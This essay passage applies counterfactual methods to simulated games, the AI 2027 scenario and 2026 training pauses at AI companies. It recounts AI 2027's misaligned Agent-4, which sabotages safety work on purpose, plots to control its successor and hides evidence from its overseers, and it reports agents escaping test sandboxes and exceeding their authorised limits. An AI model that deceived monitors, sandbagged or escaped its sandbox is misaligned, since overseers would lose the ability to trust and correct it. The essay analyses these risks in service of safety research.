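Fearon concluded that we should judge a counterfactual plausible only where we understand the mechanisms well and the range in space and time is small enough "that multiple mechanisms do not interact". The limit on space matters too. In the row of cells, a change can't affect anything fifty places away before the fiftieth step, so a historian of the row could ignore cells that far away until then.

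Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using equations from physics. In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, they simulated systems where tiny initial differences grow rapidly, such as Edward Lorenz's model of the atmosphere. They used the correct governing equations, but with slightly wrong constants or noisy measurements. They could still track the system's actual path accurately, but their estimates of where it would have gone after a change could be badly wrong.

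This is probably because measurements keep correcting an estimate of the actual path, whereas nobody can measure a path that the system didn't take. Documents correct historians in the same way. A historian who slightly misjudges Bethmann-Hollweg's character can adjust after reading the next letter in the file, but there are no letters from a Europe at peace in the summer of 1915 to correct a counterfactual account.

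In a system of this kind, an error grows roughly as

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here e₀ is the error at the start and d is the time it takes to double. With a 1 percent error that doubles every 15 turns, the forecast is 10 percent off after about 50 turns and completely wrong after about 100. Halving the initial error delays each of these points by only 15 turns. If history behaves like this, better archives will make short-range counterfactuals more accurate but will let us project them only slightly further.

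Aalaila and colleagues stress that it is very hard to tell whether a real system is chaotic or only complicated. Some parts of politics seem to damp disturbances. Before 1914, for example, the great powers settled one Balkan crisis after another. The rising error in ForecastBench-Sim is consistent with Fearon's argument but doesn't prove it, because the scores come from ordinary forecasts and are affected by the scoring problem with large numbers.

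Replays could test Fearon's limit. A researcher could run the game with and without the alliance and compare the share of games in which Rome is still alive at turn 130, then at turns 160, 190 and so on. If the gap between the two shares shrinks until it is no larger than the sampling error, the decision has stopped mattering for that outcome, and the turn at which this happens marks the range of the counterfactual. If the gap stays wide or grows, as it should after a critical juncture, a long-range claim is sound even though nobody could predict the course of any single game. Similarly, a doctor can say that smoking shortens lives without knowing when a particular smoker will die. The limit is therefore strictest for detailed stories about what would have followed and looser for claims about how likely a broad outcome was, though such claims are much harder to support outside a simulation.

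### From Freeciv to foreign ministries

Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" that people who get good at reasoning in simulated worlds will do better in the actual one. He said the ultimate validation would be for intelligence analysts to train on games and then make better forecasts about real policies. No published FOCUS results seem to show this.

There is some indirect evidence for language models. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between 30 models' scores on yes-or-no questions about Freeciv and their scores on ForecastBench, which covers real events. The correlation was strongest for forecasts 30 turns ahead, at 0.63, and fell to 0.17 at 150 turns before recovering. But the Freeciv scores correlated about as well with a general index of what models can do, so the game may mostly be measuring general ability. More encouragingly, Li and colleagues report that their overall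 score follows real forecasting results more closely than it follows a general index.

Neither comparison tests counterfactual skill, because no real-world score for it exists. Li and colleagues also found that the models best at ordinary forecasts were not consistently best at predicting the effects of a change. A good record on real events is therefore weak evidence that a model, or perhaps a person, can be trusted about an option that nobody took.

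Much of the skill in a game also comes from learning its rules. Li and colleagues built a stronger forecaster by giving GPT-5.6 Sol software tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with regularities from 447 other worlds. Its capture score was 0.13, while most models without this help scored far below zero. A historian of 1914 has no such manual and no other versions of Europe to learn from. Levy and Lebow disagree about what she most needs to know, such as how German generals would have reacted to a stronger Russia.

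The designers also choose the rules, which sometimes directly affect whether an outcome looks avoidable. Li and colleagues found that in the standard version of Freeciv, several of the computer players' personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended once they had begun. They rewrote parts of the program so that civilisations start at peace and can agree to ceasefires. Anyone who had measured the avoidability of war in the original game would have found that peace was almost impossible to restore, because of a programmer's decision. Lee and colleagues list fixed rules and rule-based opponents among the limitations of their own work, and warn that skill against them may not carry over to human-like adversaries who adapt.

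A simulation of a real crisis would have the same weakness. If its author believes that nuclear powers always step back in time, every replay of October 1962 will end peacefully, and 1,000 peaceful endings out of 1,000 will look like strong evidence. But writing the rules down lets two scholars who disagree run each other's version. Levy and Lebow, for example, could each put in their own view of how fast German fears would have grown after 1914 and see how much the chance of war depends on it.

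Richer simulations might replace fixed rules with language models that play the parts of people. Lee and colleagues suggest adding such worlds to test whether forecasters can predict how others behave under social pressure. In simulations of a historical crisis, hindsight could bias the results. A model playing Khrushchev, for example, was probably trained on hundreds of accounts of how he backed down, so a run of peaceful endings might reflect its training more than the situation in 1962. Researchers could check for this by disguising the names and dates, or by inventing a crisis with the same structure.

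People also seem to find this difficult, though there is little evidence. Lee and colleagues gave 24 of the numerical questions to ten members of the public, who spread their probabilities over five ranges of possible answers. The group's average forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from giving every range the same probability. With only ten people and two worlds, this shows little more than that people can take the test.

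Historians would make better subjects, and real archives offer a way to test whether the practice helps them. Organisers could train half of a group on simulated worlds, with scores after every round, and then ask everyone to predict what a set of unopened papers will contain, as in the tournaments that Gill and colleagues propose. If the trained half did no better at predicting, for example, what Soviet officers had orders to do in Cuba, it would be hard to justify training analysts on simulated worlds.

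## AI 2027: searching a written scenario for open decisions

Exploring a possible future by writing a scenario takes less work than building a simulation, because the writers reason through one or two courses of events instead of simulating hundreds. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes month by month how artificial intelligence might develop until it surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project, a small research group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. If the committee keeps using it, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If the committee slows down, humanity survives and a small group of Americans controls the most powerful AI.

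Historians' methods were made for past events, but anyone who wants to prevent the first ending of AI 2027 also has to work out, as a historian would, which choices could change the outcome and until when.

### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 invents a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that can do AI research, because each one helps build the next. In February 2027 it shows the government a new model, Agent-2. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Agent-3, which follows in March, programs better than the best human engineers. It also reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that carry more information than English but that people can't read.

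By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its 300,000 copies make about a year's normal progress every week. Training rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and it has come to value success above the rules OpenBrain wrote for it. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and it secretly plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

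OpenBrain's safety researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, as if the copies had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes, which look for signs of particular thoughts in the system's internal activity, also keep finding thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. The company's leaders are open to this, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and they fear that a pause would give China the lead. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

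The committee hears both sides, and neither has proof. The researchers have good evidence that their methods could not detect or remove a hidden plot, but this doesn't show that there is one. Their opponents reply that the probes often raise false alarms. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed. The committee also relies on Agent-4, the system it is judging, to run the company's cybersecurity.

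The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. The endings therefore differ by two members' votes, and if only one of them had switched, the committee would have tied.

### The rules before the outcome

Four of the rules for counterfactuals can be adapted to a future that nobody has seen.

| Rule | For a past outcome | For a future outcome |
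|---|---|---|
| Minimal rewrite | Change as little of the actual past as possible | Look for a choice that someone with authority is already weighing |
| Cotenability | Check that the antecedent, principles and consequent can hold together | Ask whether whatever would make that person choose restraint would also remove the danger |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | Look for later events that would have returned history to its course | Ask who else would restore the course, and how soon |
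| Temporal proximity | Keep the consequent close in time to the antecedent | Prefer decisions that are near and effects that follow soon after them |

The scenario has no real 2027 to stay close to, so the nearest thing to a minimal rewrite is to change a decision that someone in it already faces. A minister with two drafts in front of her could sign either one without any change in the law, the cabinet or her beliefs. But Levy's warning still applies, because if signing one of them would end her career, getting her to sign it would take a larger change than it seems.

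Cotenability is harder to judge. Suppose a company would withdraw a drug only if a trial showed that it was plainly deadly. Doctors would then have stopped prescribing it anyway, so the withdrawal would save few lives. A drug that does subtle harm could kill many more people, but the company would keep selling it. Restraint that comes only when the danger is obvious may prevent much less than it appears to.

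A planner working forwards has no archives of what the actors privately considered, and asking them is a poor substitute because people in the middle of a negotiation have reasons to mislead. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so she may work hard to prevent a disaster that would never have happened. She may also miss the decisions that turn out to matter, as the American diplomats of the 1970s usually did.

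An analyst working from a written scenario is free of hindsight, since no actual ending makes the others look unlikely. She can also test options while they are still open. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. If 25 such games all began with the committee's meeting and 10 ended in a slowdown, the share would be 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.10. That would be a rough estimate of what the players would do, and real officials under pressure might behave differently.

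Publishing a scenario about the future can change the choice it describes, whereas writing about the war of 1914 cannot prevent it. A company's directors could read about the Oversight Committee and set up a better one years earlier. *AI 2027* aims both to predict accurately and to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, and these aims can conflict. If it persuades enough people to change course, its forecast will be wrong. Publication could also make the race it describes more likely. An official who reads that China will steal the best American model and stay two months behind may decide that racing is the only sensible policy.

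AI 2027 mentions a stranger way a forecast could affect the outcome. Themes from science fiction seem to show up in the behaviour of AI systems trained on it, and a widely read story about an AI that deceives its makers could become part of that training. Forecasters can't remove these effects, but they can write down in advance what they expect under each option.

### Testing the vote

The committee's vote easily passes the adapted minimal-rewrite test. The members have the authority to slow down, they are considering it, and four of them want to do it even in the race ending. The option would meet Ferguson's requirement that people considered the alternative at the time, and it comes close to meeting Capoccia and Kelemen's requirement that it was narrowly defeated.

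Cotenability is less straightforward. Agent-4 is misaligned before anyone votes, so a vote for restraint doesn't remove the danger by itself. The vote also depends on researchers catching Agent-4. If it had hidden its plot better, there would have been no memo, leak or committee, and Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a footnote that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it. If researchers caught three in ten such plots, a committee that always chose restraint when warned, and always succeeded, would still prevent only 30 percent of the disasters.

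The slowdown ending also requires Agent-4 to be dangerous enough to take over within a few months but weak enough for the company to shut it down after the vote. This is possible because AI systems in the story improve very quickly. In the race ending, Agent-5 holds back from a coup in December because people could probably still switch it off. But AI Futures Project's later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, questions the assumption that Agent-4 could be shut down and explores what might follow if it resisted.

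The redirecting test is the hardest for the vote to pass. In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends October building a less capable model, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The President uses emergency powers to close the five next-largest American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. China considers going to war to get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a treaty but take no action. By February 2028 the President has chosen to race for victory, and in April some safety researchers beg for more time and don't get it.

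The vote delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task, by about four months, from December 2027 in the other ending to April 2028 in this one. Humanity survives because OpenBrain uses the time to return to models that reason in readable English, which lets its researchers see what is wrong with them and correct it. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, but it causes no catastrophe because the stronger American AI strikes a bargain with it.

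After the vote, the happy ending needs about six things to go right:

- the researchers expose Agent-4 and shut it down
- they find a safer design quickly
- the rival American companies agree to merge
- China doesn't go to war
- the new training method works
- the two AIs reach a deal that people can live with

If each of the six has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 0.26. As with July 1914, other routes to a good ending may exist, so the total chance of avoiding disaster may be higher.

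The answer also depends on which outcome a reader wants to avoid. The vote matters a great deal for avoiding human extinction, but it hardly matters for avoiding the arrival of superintelligence before anyone is ready. Voting to slow down brings about a third outcome, the control of the world's most powerful technology by a handful of people.

The vote, set in October 2027, is also far in the future for a claim of this kind, since AI 2027 was finished thirty months earlier. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less well grounded after the end of 2026, and that progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower than it describes.

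### Choices that came earlier

Several people in the story could have changed its course before October.

| Choice | Who decides | Is anyone weighing it? | Who could restore the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights against foreign states, before February 2027 | OpenBrain and the government | Partly | Chinese spies, who have been inside the company for years |
| Keep the AI's reasoning in English, March 2027 | OpenBrain | Not in the story | Any rival willing to use the faster design |
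| Negotiate a treaty with China, August 2027 | The President | Yes | Whoever can cheat without detection |
| Stop using Agent-4, September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Yes | DeepCent, two months behind |
| Slow down, October 2027 | The Oversight Committee | Yes | DeepCent, and other American companies |

Security matters because it affects the later choices. The main argument against restraint in September and October is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and it is that close largely because it stole Agent-2. OpenBrain's security staff had seen the danger, but the company mostly blocked policies that would slow research. In February, the President turns down nationalisation and adds some security requirements to a contract, too late to stop the theft. Better security in 2026 would not have prevented Agent-4, but it might have given the committee enough time to stop it without losing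 the lead.

The change from English to neuralese may be the most important decision in the story, though nobody debates it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an explanatory note that if the first AIs to automate research still thought in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenBrain returns to English in the slowdown ending, but by then the change greatly slows its research. Agent-4 could make research 70 times faster, while its safer replacement makes it only 20 times faster. Ferguson's rule would exclude the option of keeping English because nobody in the story considers it, but Schroeder's would include it. Schroeder's rule seems better here because a company could easily put the question on an agenda. A rival might still adopt the faster design, so one company's refusal would work best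 if the others agreed to refuse too.

A treaty does best on the redirecting test because it binds the country most likely to restore the race. It also comes up repeatedly. American officials discuss one in August but prefer to extend their lead, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats fail. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in November, and the President refuses because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, the two sides again fail to agree in December, mainly because neither wants to be seen as giving in. The option is open in the sense that the President could take it, but he always has what seems to him a good reason not to.

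After the vote to race, the gap between what people could do and what they are likely to do becomes very wide. Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none appears. The committee could still stop it in November, so avoidability as the formula defines it remains fairly high, but the members no longer see any reason to try. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. An inevitability curve would probably approach 1 some weeks before that, because by then nobody expects the committee to act.

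### A real decision or a device

AI 2027 developed its race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The October split did not come from searching the story for its most important decision. Scholars often find critical junctures similarly, by working back from a result. The late split lets readers compare two endings with nearly the same history, but it also makes one vote seem to decide the whole story.

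In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained why the scenario has a second ending. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were, and thought that two endings would appeal to more readers.

He also said that they tried for some time to write an ending with a slowdown longer than two or three months, since safety researchers might well need more time. They couldn't make one seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. Lifland agreed that people in the published ending get luckier than they should. So by their account, the committee in October 2027 could still choose a short slowdown with an uncertain result, but it probably no longer had the safer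 option of a long one.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, is favorable to the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Even if the good ending is very unlikely, the vote on whether to slow down can still be a decision point. If slowing down raised the chance of survival from 5 to 15 percent, it would be well worth choosing, although the bad outcome would not count as avoidable for anyone who requires better than even odds.

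The vote is best understood as a real choice that the authors placed late for the sake of the story, and they don't offer it as a plan. They favor slowing down over racing but reject many of the choices in both branches. Their later advice concerns the earlier, wider decision about a treaty. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they called in July 2026 for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Co-author Thomas Larsen said that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

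### How the forecast has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
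|---|---|---|
| Best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how they combined the measures. They averaged by category because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75 percent. One of the weakest results concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that this was mostly because the scenario started from too high an estimate. After the scenario was published, an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools had slowed programmers down in early 2025.

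The SWE-bench result may also understate progress. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the test as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed (27.6 percent of the test) and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty checks that reject correct answers. These faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the whole test, so a model that solved the problems honestly could have scored at most about 84 percent, just short of the predicted 85.

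For 2026, the scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a revenue figure well above the scenario's. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, reported that the company was seeking a valuation little more than half the scenario's.

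The length of the software tasks an AI can complete would be a better guide to its abilities, but it is becoming hard to measure. To keep pace with the scenario, a model would need to complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already guessed that by the end of 2026 nobody would be able to say with confidence whether the rapid improvement would begin in 2027.

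The slower pace delays the decisions as well as the technology. The vote comes 30 months after publication, so at 65 percent of the pace it would fall in about February 2029 (30 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 46 months). At the same pace, the scenario's year of rapid improvement would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifts it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. People therefore have more time than in the scenario to improve security, decide about readable reasoning or negotiate.

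The smaller lead makes those decisions harder for any one company. OpenBrain can hesitate because its American rivals are months behind, but in Veld's follow-up two of them are only one month behind. A company that paused for two months in that world would only change which company was in front. As with the two allies who could each supply enough troops for an invasion, avoiding the outcome would take a group of companies, or a government with power over all of them.

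The grading covers trends far better than choices. A reader who commented on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. Nobody can yet check the claims that matter most for avoidability, such as how a committee would vote or whether a slowdown would last. Accurate revenue forecasts show that the authors understood the trend in 2025, but they are weak evidence about these claims or about what a frightened President would do.

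### Several futures instead of one

A detailed story is bound to be wrong in many places. Lifland told AXRP that he would have given the particular goals that Agent-4 acquires perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. But choosing the most likely event at every step can still produce an unlikely history. Lifland imagined a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picked the more likely event would never include one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 percent.

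In their 2000 article *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems*, Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that world politics resembles evolution more than the motion of planets, because accidents and earlier events keep changing its course. They proposed that scholars reason forwards through several scenarios instead of predicting a single result. The scholar separates what is settled from what is uncertain, follows the main uncertainties into different futures, and notes the early signs that would show which one is happening.

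Each of these scenarios is a counterfactual whose antecedent may still come true. Lebow, in his work on July 1914, asks what would have followed if the archduke had lived. In a forward scenario, a scholar asks what will follow if a treaty fails. Both need connecting principles that are consistent with one another. The forward version has an advantage, because events will eventually show which antecedent came true and the scholar can then check at least that scenario's consequent.

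Applied to AI, the method would divide the story much earlier than October 2027. Two uncertainties, whether the leading companies stay close together and whether their best systems reason in a form people can read, combine to give four futures. A short pause by one company could do a lot of good if there is a clear leader and systems are readable, but very little if rivals are close and systems are unreadable. An official can watch for signs of each future, such as a company announcing a new form of internal reasoning, without believing the scenario's account of any particular committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved some way towards this by exploring other branches as they wrote and offering prizes for rival scenarios.

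### Events that would change a forecast

Scenarios leave an official with a long list of possible signs that she needs some way to rank. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is a leading figure, tried one method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three forecasters with outstanding records, asking which events would greatly change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a simple version of the Bayesian networks that Scoblic and colleagues used for China. Its branches are possible events, and each ends in a forecast of the final outcome.

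Another group of skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average about nine times as informative. Only a handful of forecasters made the estimates, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

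A simple way to score an event E for its effect on a forecast of an outcome U is

expected shift = P(E) × |P(U if E) − P(U)| + P(not E) × |P(U if not E) − P(U)|

An event scores highly if learning whether it happened would, on average, change the forecast a lot. The next table uses invented numbers for an official who gives a 0.14 chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2035.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected shift |
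|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company uses AI whose reasoning people can't read | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| A joint committee votes to keep using an AI that its researchers distrust | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.136 | 0.007 |

The vote would be far more alarming if it happened, but it is so unlikely in that form that she would learn little by watching for it. The design change scores nearly seven times higher.

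In a related project the same year, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together forecasters who feared an AI catastrophe and others who thought it very unlikely. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. Even the best of these events would have closed only a small part of the gap, much as the altered pasts in the China study hardly changed the forecasts. People who disagree about AI in 2026 may therefore still disagree after seeing the same events over the next few years.

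An event can have a high score without being a decision point. If an AI system escaped from its test environment, many forecasts would change, but nobody would have chosen the escape. A company's decision to adopt unreadable reasoning, like Taiwan's decision to arm itself, may also be evidence about whoever made it. If it is a sign that the company is careless, forbidding the design would reduce the risk by less than the table implies.

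## The AI pauses of 2026: judging a decision before its outcome is known

*AI 2027* imagined a company deciding whether to stop using its best system while a rival was close behind. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, faced milder versions of that choice. Both slowed parts of their work on safety grounds and kept releasing new models. Nobody knows yet how this will turn out, or whether either company could still slow down for longer.

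### Putting a date on the question

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could cancel a training run in an afternoon, and so could Sam Altman at OpenAI, just as Bush could have called off the invasion of Iraq. But knowing that they have this power tells us little unless we also know whether they would use it when stopping would hurt their companies. A company that stops while its rivals carry on risks losing customers, staff and investors, and Levy would count that as a good reason to refuse.

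The answer also depends on how long the slowdown must last and who must join it, so it helps to ask the question twice, both times as of 3 December 2026.

| | One company | The industry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The leaders of Anthropic or OpenAI | All the companies building the most capable systems, or governments with power over them |
| Option | Hold back training of the next model for six months | Hold back training for a year |
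| Condition | They judge the training unsafe, and rivals carry on | They judge the training unsafe |
| Horizon | The hold begins by the end of 2027 | The same |
| Threshold | Better than even odds that the hold lasts | The same |

The six-month figure is based on how close the race is. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A leader that paused for six months would therefore probably lose its place. The one-year figure comes from Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches its most dangerous abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

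### What the companies held back

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by slowing down its training (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026). For two weeks it paused training that prepared its latest models for release, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). In September, another agent reached the internet from a training run that should have been sealed off.

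After the second escape, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had its own AI agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

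In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor (February 2026) in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In August it paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

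| Company | What it held back | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | All training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | It released a successor on 17 November |
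| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

The fourth row differs from the others because a company can withhold a model from the public and still train the next one. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. About seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while it was holding back pretraining. It has since put the general release of newer models on hold.

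The holds on training were also partial. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

### Testing Anthropic's willingness to wait

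One hypothesis is that Anthropic would delay its next model for six months if it judged the training unsafe, even while its rivals carried on. The other is that competition now rules out such a delay, and Anthropic will wait only as long as its competitive position allows.

Both companies paused some training for a few weeks in 2026, so they were able to do that. These pauses are much weaker evidence that either could have paused for six months, because every pause in training so far has been shorter than the few months that usually separate the companies. Even a company that would never give up its position could have done everything in the table.

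The February policy is nearly decisive evidence for the competition explanation. If Anthropic meant to hold back whatever its rivals did, it had little reason to make pausing depend on its lead. But its leaders may have dropped the promise for legal reasons and still have intended to stop if necessary. Amodei now writes that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely, "we would stop". That is weak evidence, since a chief executive would write it under either hypothesis.

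The August pause was a hoop test. A company unwilling to give up a few weeks of risky training would certainly not give up six months. Anthropic passed, but so would many companies that put their competitive position first.

The delay to pretraining is the best evidence that Anthropic would wait. Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted it, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. This matters because of the cotenability problem with restraint. A company gives up less by stopping after a break-in that makes headlines, because rivals and regulators can see the danger too. Stopping is harder when the danger is ambiguous, and in November Anthropic held back without a public scandal forcing it to.

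But nearly everything known about the delay comes from Anthropic. A critic at techtrenches.dev complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Amodei also published his essay eleven days after the company's shares began trading, when a reputation for care was worth having. However, the same critic found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the critic accepts that Anthropic did move something. Historians would make the same distinction between a memoir and a sworn statement.

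Last, Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and give people time to study each model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. This is the outlet's own inference, but a reasonable one, because if 60 days is right and a company acting alone waits only 14, something is stopping it from waiting longer. Amodei also says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, so the difference is only moderately weak evidence for competition.

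The next table puts rough numbers on these judgements. It starts from even odds, and each likelihood takes account of the rows above it.

| Evidence | Type | Chance if Anthropic would wait | Chance if it wouldn't | Probability that it would wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.50 |
| Drops its pledge in February | Smoking gun for competition | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Pauses riskier training in August | Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
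| Delays pretraining without an incident | Weak, but the best on this side | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Waits 14 days and asks for 60 to 90 | Weak | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The final probability is about one in five, and it depends mostly on the first row. It rises to 0.45 for a reader who thinks lawyers explain the February change and sets the first row's likelihoods at 0.3 and 0.5. If that reader also starts at 2 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, it rises to 0.62. Reasonable people could hold either view, so the evidence leans against a six-month hold but doesn't settle the matter.

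OpenAI's record is thinner. Its two pauses in training followed escapes, and it resumed as soon as it had made repairs, which a careful company and a hurried one would both have done. Both pauses are therefore hoop tests that OpenAI passed. OpenAI based its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra on internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, which shows that the company acts on its own warnings, at least about releases. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". There is no record of OpenAI delaying a large training run when nothing had gone wrong.

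People inside both companies are discussing longer holds. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about the debates, and Exame reports that the options include keeping future models in the laboratories and halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced such a decision. Ferguson's rule would allow a counterfactual with a longer hold if somebody wrote these discussions down.

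### Would rivals fill the gap?

Suppose Anthropic did wait six months. The redirecting test then depends on how close its rivals are, and a simple bound is

delay to the frontier = the smaller of D and G

where D is the length of the hold and G is the leader's lead over the nearest developer who doesn't join it. A hold delays the most advanced AI in the world only until the next developer catches up. If the leader waits six months with a rival two months behind, the frontier slips by two months. If every American company waits a year and Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, it slips by six to twelve months. If the company that waits isn't in front, it doesn't slip at all.

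The bound assumes that rivals neither speed up nor slow down in response. They might slow down if they were partly copying the leader, or speed up if its frustrated engineers joined them. So far the evidence mostly shows that rivals were not waiting. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have planned these before it could have known of Anthropic's delay, so they are weak evidence of how Google would respond to a longer delay.

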